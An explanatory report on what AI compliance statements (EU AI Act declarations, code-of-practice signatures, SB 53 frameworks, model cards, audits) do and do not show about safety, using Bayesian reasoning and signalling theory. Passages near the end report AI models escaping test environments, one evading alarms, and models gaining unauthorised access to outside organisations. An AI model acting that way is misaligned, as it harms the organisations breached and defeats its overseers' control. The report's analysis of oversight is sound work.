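# Compliance statements as evidence of AI safety: what readers can infer from them

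## Kinds of compliance statement and what each one asserts

A compliance statement is a published claim by a company, or by an assessor it pays, that a product or practice meets a law, a standard or the company's own rules. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) publish many of these statements. European Union (EU) law will require a declaration of conformity and a CE mark for some AI systems, and developers of general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Model cards began as a voluntary research practice, and vendors show audit reports and certificates to their business customers.

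People outside a company read its compliance statements as evidence because they have little else. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system usually cannot inspect the training data or test logs, so it draws conclusions about the product from a signed page or a badge on a website. How much it can infer depends first on what the company has asserted, which may be much narrower than the heading on the page.

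### Four propositions, and who checks them

The European Commission, in *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example of a high-risk use of AI. A vendor of such software could be asserting any of four things when it publishes a compliance statement:

1. A document exists. The vendor has written, say, a plan for finding and reducing bias.
2. Someone followed a process. Staff ran the tests in the plan and recorded the results.
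3. The product meets a legal requirement.
4. The product is unlikely to cause harm. It will seldom turn down a good applicant because of her age or her surname.

None of these propositions entails the next. Staff may never read a plan, or they can run every test faithfully and find that the software fails. The third proposition doesn't entail the fourth because the law leaves room for judgement. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the company to reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so two vendors could meet both articles with quite different error rates. The fourth doesn't entail the third either, since a harmless program that keeps no log of its operation would break the Act's record-keeping rule.

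It also matters who did the checking. In a first-party assessment, the company that makes the product checks it. In a second-party assessment, the buyer does, and in a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does. The statement "this system meets the requirements" can rest on a first-party or a third-party assessment, and readers can't tell which from the statement alone. A third-party assessor's independence is also limited, since the company normally picks and pays it.

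### The EU declaration of conformity and the CE mark

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats AI much as older EU laws treat toys or lifts. The company that puts the product on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has to show that it meets a set of requirements and then sign a statement that it does. This duty covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI in certain uses (Annex III), among them hiring, education, credit and border control. In the Act, showing that a system meets the requirements is called conformity assessment. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists seven requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity.

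*Article 47* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the provider to draw up a declaration for each high-risk system, keep it up to date, and hold it ready for national authorities for ten years. The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing it up. *Annex V* lists what the declaration must contain. The CV software's vendor would have to give the system's name and type and its own name and address, and state that it issues the declaration under its sole responsibility and that the system conforms to the Act. Because job applications hold personal data, it would also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. It would cite any official standards it used, and a named person would sign and date the declaration.

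Annex V does not require an error rate, a test result or an account of the remaining risks. Its wording goes no further than the third proposition.

A provider who uses the CE mark makes the same assertion as in the declaration. The Act defines the mark as a marking by which a provider indicates conformity, and AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, describes it in a guide for providers as "a key indicator (but not a test)". If an outside body took part in the assessment, its identification number must follow the letters, so a CE mark without a number should mean that the provider did the checking alone. Neither the declaration nor the mark applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but a vendor who builds a high-risk system on such a model signs the declaration for that system.

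### Internal control, step by step

Annex III of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists eight categories of system. For seven of them (critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes), no outside assessor examines the system before it goes on sale. Instead, the provider carries out the three checks in Annex VI, a procedure the Act calls internal control.

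1. **The quality management system.** The provider verifies that its own policies and procedures meet Article 17 of the Act. AESIA counts 13 elements that the provider must have documented. The detail may vary with the size of the company.
2. **The technical file.** The provider examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. In AESIA's guide this takes four moves: collect the documents, confirm that they cover every requirement, assess the system against each requirement, and record how. Depending on the requirement, the third move may involve trials or tests of the system as well as reading.
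3. **The design process.** The provider verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with the technical file. AESIA advises giving this job to staff who have the right qualifications and know the system.

Once the provider has done these three things, AESIA regards the assessment as "carried out and passed". The provider then signs.

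Two of the three checks concern the company's organisation and its paperwork. The second covers the product's behaviour, but only through a file that the provider wrote. If that file contains no test for bias against older applicants, the third check will not expose the gap, because it only compares practice with the file. The procedure can help a careful provider find real faults, but a careless provider can also complete it and sign the same declaration. Smaller companies may also submit the technical file in a simplified form, so two declarations with identical wording can be based on files of very different depth.

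A declaration also applies only to a particular version of the system. The provider has to assess the system again after a substantial modification, such as a new intended purpose or an unplanned change that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned for and described in the original file do not count as substantial.

The public can see the declaration more easily than the evidence behind it. In the European Commission's edition, *Annex 8* requires providers to enter a copy of the declaration in an EU database, along with any certificate from an outside body. *Article 71* says most of that database will be open to everyone, except entries for law enforcement and migration systems. The database covers the uses in Annex III, so a buyer of a lift or toy containing AI has to ask the seller for the declaration. The provider keeps the technical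 file and must produce it when a market surveillance authority (the national office that polices products on sale) asks for it. The authority must by law keep the file confidential.

Some providers will not sign a declaration. A company whose product falls within an Annex III category may conclude that the product poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It then has to document that reasoning and register the system, but it does not have to meet the seven requirements.

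### Which systems need an outside body

The biometrics category of Annex III covers remote identification of people, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. For these systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and common specifications are the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise the assessment must involve a notified body, which is a public or private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

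A notified body has powers that no outsider has under internal control. It examines the quality system and the technical file, and where relevant it gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. If all other means prove insufficient, it can get access to the trained model. It can refuse the certificate, and after issuing one it carries out periodic audits. Both kinds of declaration state that the system conforms, but one with a notified body's number also indicates that an outside body carried out an assessment.

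AI inside regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the law for that product. According to AESIA, a notified body must always take part for lifts and cableways, but for toys only where the manufacturer has not fully applied the harmonised standards. Where such a law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer may use it only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements. AESIA noted that in December 2025 there were no harmonised standards for those requirements and no notified bodies under the Act.

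The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The legislators attributed these dates to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. A system on sale before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

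As of 2026, the Act does not yet require a declaration for high-risk software, so a vendor who advertises such software as "AI Act compliant" cannot be referring to a mandatory one. A CE mark on an AI product now on sale is there under another law, such as the rules for toys or medical devices.

### A signature on the EU code of practice

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All providers of these models must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can choose to show compliance with these duties through the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code,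 including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The signature commits the company to future conduct. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form, and that the company may withdraw at any time. When the code was new, the Commission added that a signatory would not necessarily have broken its commitments if it had yet to implement every measure. A signature is therefore good evidence that a company has promised to follow a process, but at least at first it was only weak evidence that the company was already doing so.

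Signing a code of practice also has only a modest legal effect. A provider that applies a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the product complies. Under the European Union's amending law, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission assessed the code and found it adequate, but that finding covers the code's text, not the conduct of its signatories.

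A company can also sign only part of a code. The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI signed only the last. A headline could fairly say that xAI has signed the EU code, but the company still has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

Most of the documentation behind these statements is not public. In the commitment reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories agree to draw up model documentation and keep it current. According to *Transparency, Copyright, Security*, by the law firm Kennedys, the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisory arm for these models) receives technical documentation, companies that build on the model receive what they need to integrate it, and the public receives a smaller part of the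 information.

### California's safety frameworks and transparency reports

California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

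The statutory text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of matters, including how it uses national and international standards and sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds. If a framework says "we will not release a model that gives substantial help in making biological weapons until we have added safeguards", publishing it establishes that the company has this policy and legally obliges the company to follow it. It does not show that anyone else has found that the threshold is in the right place or that the safeguards would work.

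The transparency report covers a single model, and the developer must publish it by the model's release. It describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, among other things. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, so its report asserts the second proposition and includes some results. The developer need not publish the full assessments. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, notes that large developers must also update the framework every year and report catastrophic-risk assessments to the state.

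A company can comply with every publication duty in SB 53 and still have a dangerous model. The legislature knew this when it wrote the law, and did not present disclosure as a guarantee of safety. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of securing safety and accountability. The act's findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

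### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that each trained model come with a short document called a model card. The card would give the model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and its results broken down by group, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. One example in the paper is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It gives separate error rates by age and gender and shows that, among the people the model labelled as smiling, mistakes were far more common for older men. It also warns that the model is unsuitable for detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only what a face looked like.

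That card shows the limits of what this kind of statement asserts. It asserts that a particular model made errors at particular rates on a particular set of celebrity photographs, not that the model would work on security-camera footage or that any given use of it was safe.

The large AI developers have since expanded the model card into a long report, often called a "system card", that covers tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour as well as ordinary performance. Usually no individual signs these reports; the company is responsible for them as publisher. SB 53 allows a developer to include its transparency report in one, so a single document may contain both compulsory and voluntary passages without marking which are which. Of the statements covered here, the model card bears most directly on the fourth proposition, because it contains measurements of what the model does. Some developers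 also add their own judgement that the overall risk is low. Developers keep most of the supporting material (prompts, transcripts, scoring rules, discarded runs) to themselves.

The EU code's Model Documentation Form resembles a model card, but it is meant mainly for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. It helps a provider record the information the AI Act requires, and a provider can complete it without publishing a card.

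### Audit reports and certificates

Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Third parties issue both documents, which concern the organisation more than the product.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created SOC 2. A company seeking a SOC 2 report describes its system and its controls, such as who may log in to its servers and how it approves changes to software. An independent accounting firm then signs an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are sound. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Every report must cover security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Customers can normally read the full report under a confidentiality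 agreement, while the public sees only the company's announcement that it has a report. For the CV software, a clean SOC 2 opinion on security would be evidence that outsiders cannot easily steal the applications, but not evidence about whether the software ranks older applicants lower.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation governs its work on AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks. The certificate covers only the activities in its scope line, for instance "development of recruitment software at the Dublin office". Its holder can show that it has a process for assessing the risks of its AI and that an auditor found the process working. The standard sets no maximum error rate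 for products. The certificate also does not replace the EU's procedure under the AI Act. AESIA recommends the standard to providers, but only harmonised standards and common specifications carry a general presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements.

### The kinds side by side

The table's last column gives the furthest of the four propositions that each form of statement commits its issuer to. A company may claim more than the form requires.

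| Statement | Who signs or issues it | Who checks | Backing, and who may see it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity and CE mark | The provider | The provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | Technical file; authorities on request | A legal requirement is met |
| Signature on the EU code of practice | A senior executive of the model's provider | The AI Office, after the signature | Model documentation; the AI Office and, in part, companies that build on the model | A promise to follow a process |
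| SB 53 framework | The developer, as publisher | The developer | Internal procedures; mostly the developer alone | A document exists, with a legal duty to follow it |
| SB 53 transparency report | The developer, as publisher | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Full risk assessments; mostly the developer alone | A process was followed, with summary results |
| Model card | The developer, as publisher | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Test logs and transcripts; mostly the developer alone | A process was followed, with measured results |
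| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The same firm | Description of controls and the auditor's tests; customers under a confidentiality agreement | A process was followed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The same body | Audit report; normally the company and its auditor | A process was followed |

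## How much a statement should change an estimate of risk

How much a compliance statement should change a reader's view of a product depends mostly on how often vendors of bad products would make the same statement. When almost every vendor publishes a declaration, a buyer learns almost nothing from seeing one, even if every vendor signed in good faith.

### Bayes' rule, with an invented example

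Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If 80 products in a hundred are sound and 20 are seriously defective, the odds that a randomly chosen product is sound are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is then:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the share of sound products that have the evidence, divided by the share of defective products that have it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the product is sound unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

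In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products for sorting job applications, 200 have a serious defect. Vendors publish a self-declaration for 95% of the sound products and 90% of the defective ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a declaration raises the odds that a product is sound from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1. Counting products gives the same result. Of the 940 products with a declaration, 760 are sound and 180 are defective, so seeing a declaration lowers a buyer's estimate of the chance of a serious defect from 20% to about 19%.

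The other rows of the table come from the same sum.

| Evidence | Sound products that have it | Defective products that have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a serious defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| A self-declaration | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 19% |
| No self-declaration | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| A pass in an independent test | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 7% |
| A fail in the same test | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 78% |
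| A signature from an assessor who skips the test half the time | 97.5% | 65% | 1.5 | 14% |

A missing declaration changes the estimate much more than a declaration does, because few products in this market lack one, and a larger share of those are defective. A missing declaration is harder to interpret where many good vendors also publish nothing. In the last row, the assessor signs half the products without looking at them and tests the rest. Half the defective products are signed untested, and 30% of the other half pass the test, so 65% of defective products are signed. The test is as good as before, but a buyer who can't tell which signed products were tested gets less than half the benefit. Estimating how often real assessors do this requires evidence about auditors.

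The estimate depends mostly on how often vendors declare defective products compliant. Even if they declared every sound product compliant, instead of 95% of them, the estimate after a declaration would still be 18%. The useful question is therefore what would stop a defective product from getting a badge.

Several statements may also amount to one piece of evidence. A reader can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. An EU declaration of conformity, the CE mark on the product and the copy in the EU database are all based on one technical file, so a buyer should count them as one piece of evidence. Even five independent self-declarations, each with a ratio of 1.06, would lower the estimate only from 20% to 16%.

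Buyers also need some idea of how common the defect is before they can turn a pass into a probability, and they seldom know this. A product that passes the independent test has a 7% chance of being defective if a fifth of the products on the market are defective, and a 24% chance if half are.

### When good and bad producers behave differently

The percentages in the example were assumed, but in a real market they result from vendors' choices. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on whether a vendor with a bad product has a reason to act differently from one with a good product.

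In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used the job market to set out the main condition for a signal to be informative. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. If studying takes more effort for less productive people, there is some amount of education that only more productive people find worth getting. The degree then identifies them, even if they learned nothing useful on the course. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because it is harder for less productive people to obtain, and being equally hard for everyone would not be enough by itself.

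An independent test can meet Spence's condition. Suppose each attempt costs the vendor $100,000, the vendor may try again after a failure, and a retest is as likely to catch a defect as the first test was. With the pass rates above, a sound product needs about 1.05 attempts on average and a defective one about 3.3, so the certificate costs about $105,000 for a sound product and $333,000 for a defective one. If the certificate brings in $200,000 of extra business, only vendors with sound products have a reason to apply. If it brings in $500,000, vendors with defective products will also keep paying until they pass, and the certificate will carry no information. A test that separates products well when little depends on it can therefore fail once large contracts require it, unless the laboratory limits attempts or publishes failures.

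Cheap talk, such as "We take safety seriously", is at the other extreme. It is free to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener, but only to the extent that the two sides want the same outcome. Vendors and buyers do want some of the same things. For example, neither gains if a buyer uses a smile detector to judge job applicants' emotions and then demands a refund, so a vendor's warning against that use is fairly believable. But the vendor wants the buyer to believe the product is safe enough to buy whether or not it is.

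Signing a compliance statement is free for any vendor, but a legal penalty can make the statement stronger evidence because only a dishonest vendor risks a fine. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that someone detects the falsehood and enforces the law. A vendor still profits from signing falsely if the gain exceeds the expected penalty plus the expected losses from a damaged reputation, lost contracts and private lawsuits.

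A fine for lying only deters vendors who know the truth. A vendor that never tested its software for age bias may sincerely believe there is none, so the fine won't stop it from signing. For signed statements to help readers tell biased software from unbiased software in that case, the law also has to punish vendors for failing to check.

### What a false statement could cost under SB 53 and the AI Act

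SB 53 penalizes more than false statements. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four failures for which a large developer can face a civil penalty: not publishing or sending a required document in compliant form, making a statement that violates the law, not reporting an incident, and not following its own safety framework. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

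A $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue even for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. If a developer put the chance of detection at 10% (an invented figure), its expected penalty for one violation would be $100,000. Penalties for several violations could add up, but $100,000 seems unlikely to deter a company that stands to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a month early. The law also exempts a developer's good-faith statements about risk if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

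Other parts of SB 53 raise the chance of detecting a false statement. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also bars them from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a violation or a serious danger. An engineer who knows that a published test never took place is more likely to expose the false statement than an official reading the framework.

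The AI Act's fines are much larger. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, a provider of general-purpose models that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, and at the same invented 10% chance of a penalty, its expected penalty would be €60 million. That is enough to affect a decision about whether to run a set of tests. Both calculations use the maximum fine, but a regulator may ask for far less.

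These fines do not yet cover declarations for high-risk software, because the duties for those systems do not apply yet. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

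### Enforcement so far

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and order a provider to make changes. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit with these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

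The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office had asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of them had not published the training data summary that the Act requires. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

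Two incidents that summer gave the office more specific questions to ask. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent requests to both, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. This does not show that the documents were false, but a regulator with legal powers found that it needed more than the companies had chosen to disclose.

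In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open in December, though Faisal reports that the decision may slip into January. These would be the first proceedings under the Act's rules for these models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question whether the EU's powers extend to incidents of this kind.

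California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It did not cover the OpenAI break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after the governor vetoed his broader bill, told Pho that this was a mistake.

A reader who wants to estimate the chance of detection has little evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic reported these incidents themselves, so the cases show how regulators respond to a known event, not whether they would notice a false sentence in a model card that nobody had contradicted. Companies may also disclose less if they find that disclosure mainly brings them investigations. The AI Office has opened other channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, with several researchers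 and members of the European Parliament, argue that this is not enough. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

A weak signal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but the ratio can also fall below 1, which means a product with a badge is more likely to be bad than one without. This can happen through adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those the other side least wants. In insurance, for example, people who expect to make a claim have more reason to buy a policy, and the insurer can't tell who they are.

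Privacy seals on websites offered a way to measure the effect. From the late 1990s, TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its seal on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal. He took about half a million of the most visited sites from a large US internet provider's records and matched them against TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list.

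The data on which sites were trustworthy came from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. It entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also used a virtual computer to install programs offered by the sites and scan for spyware, and it checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed an automated test of trustworthiness, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Trustworthy sites were 0.45 times as likely to have the seal as untrustworthy ones (the likelihood ratio), so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less than before, although most certified sites passed. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have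 more ways to fail the test.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it earned a fee for each site it approved. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. After 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, it had not required any member to change anything. In Spence's terms, the seal cost a bad site no more than a good one, while a bad site may have had more to gain from it. A well-known shop already has its customers' trust, but a site that installs hidden software has to get that trust from another source. This is the most likely explanation for Edelman's data on who held the seal, but he did not test it.

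He also found that the seal became less reliable over time. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 were untrustworthy, against 3.4% of all 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. He thinks the reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which later members could exploit until users noticed. The evidence for this decline is weaker than for his main finding, because he had to judge the early members by their behaviour years later.

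A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed, about 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4. With so few failures, that ratio could easily be due to chance, and among the sites with downloads or forms Edelman's estimate is in the opposite direction. The stricter checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

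There are two reasons to be careful with the study. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, so a site that failed the tests had not necessarily broken the rules, although ordinary visitors may have read the seal as a promise of good behaviour in general. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Even if both claims are true, they do not establish the seal as a useful signal, because they do not show whether certified sites were better than the rest.

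The numbers describe websites from twenty years ago and do not transfer to AI vendors, but a similar pattern could occur wherever a badge is voluntary, cheap to get and lightly checked. This is less of a worry for a statement that every vendor must publish, because vendors then don't choose whether to have one.

### What statements are good for

A statement that barely changes a reader's estimate may still be worth requiring. SB 53 is based on that view. Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they apply, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that public bodies can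 check it. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The most direct benefit of a compliance statement is liability. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework might have suffered only embarrassment, but now it can face a penalty. This depends on the statement being precise enough to be false, as "We will not release a model that scores above 50% on this test without extra safeguards" is. A statement like "we consider biological risks carefully" is so vague that it could hardly be false. Penalties for broken promises also give developers a reason to promise less, and SB 53 lets them set their own thresholds. The liability also may not help those harmed, since a hospital or job applicant cannot collect SB 53's civil penalty and would need a contract or another law to recover a loss.

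Statements also let outsiders compare companies with each other and with their own past. If three vendors report error rates for older applicants on the same test, a buyer can rank them without knowing the true rates in use, but not if each vendor picks its own test and definition of an error. Comparison also needs nearly every company to take part, which is a point in favour of legal duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Even a legal duty can leave gaps. Euractiv reports that many developers have provided only a brief summary of their training data, or none.

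The benefit least visible to readers is the work a company has to do before it can make a statement. Someone has to collect the test results before signing, and may find that nobody ran the test. TRUSTe's claim that every certified site had to change something is an example, if the changes were real. Such work can lower the share of defective products in the market, which is 20% in the invented example, even when the likelihood ratio stays at 1. If a law requiring declarations led vendors to repair half the defective products, the chance of a defect would fall from 20% to 10% for every buyer, though no buyer could use a declaration to tell a repaired product from a defective one. Buyers benefit in this way only if the company does the work before deciding to sell and the person who signs can delay the sale. A company that fills in the form after fixing the launch date gets little of this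 benefit for the money it spends on paperwork.

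## Judging the safety tests reported in a model card

Readers need to interpret the measurements in a model card before they can infer much about risk. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 55% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and concludes that the model could not give a novice much help in making a biological weapon. Even if the score is accurate, the conclusion could be wrong, because it also depends on assumptions about the questions, the testers' effort and how well people do on the same test.

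McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for finding those assumptions, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for what a developer should report about a test, and a grader scores each one as a full point, half a point or nothing. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons, though much of it would apply equally well to a test of hacking ability.

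### From a score to a claim about risk

The developer should name the threat the test represents, including the kind of attacker and the ability that would help them. STREAM's sample answer describes a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 to spend. Such a group lacks specialised laboratory technique, which is a major barrier, so a troubleshooting test measures help that the group needs. The same score would be much weaker evidence about a government laboratory that already has skilled staff.

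Some tests can rule out a dangerous ability but can't confirm one. The test in STREAM's sample report uses multiple-choice questions, which are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Science undergraduates score 60%, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level ability. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has that ability, and a reason to test further. The invented model's score of 55% is therefore reassuring, if the rest of the report is sound.

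The result may be unreliable if the marking was poor. A model looks weaker than it is if the answer key contains mistakes or the marking is so strict that it rejects a correct answer in different units. If such faults lowered the invented model's score by ten percentage points, its real score would be 65%, which is over the threshold. Developers often use another AI model to mark free-text answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated markers favoured models from their own family. A reader should therefore look for a comparison with human markers. In STREAM's sample, three experts with doctorates in microbiology re-marked a tenth of the answers.

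The card should also identify which version of the model was tested. Developers often test an early copy, because training continues until shortly before release. The evaluation group METR (2026) based its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, on an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November. STREAM asks the developer to estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in ability. Safeguards also affect scores, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score low regardless of its ability. An attacker who gets around the refusals can still use that ability. An ability test is therefore most informative on a version without safeguards, while a test of the released version shows how well the safeguards work.

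Elicitation is the effort to draw out what a model can do, through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation produces low scores that readers can mistake for evidence of safety. For example, a model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 89% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

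Outside testers often have little time with a model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) tested the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

A reader needs to know the margin of error for any percentage and what the total includes. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos 5.2 escaped from a weakly protected test environment without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the rate across all runs was about 16%. Both rates are valid, but the higher one is more relevant to someone who has found a way to stop the model from refusing.

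Scores also mean little without a human comparison. A model's score of 55% would be reassuring if novices scored 60%, but alarming if specialists scored 40%. The comparison is fair only if the people took the same test in the same format and had a reason to try, so STREAM recommends reporting who they were, how the testers recruited them and how their conditions differed from the model's.

Finally, readers can check whether the developer stated, preferably before testing, what result would have changed its mind. If it would have called the risk low whatever the score, its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so readers learn nothing from it.

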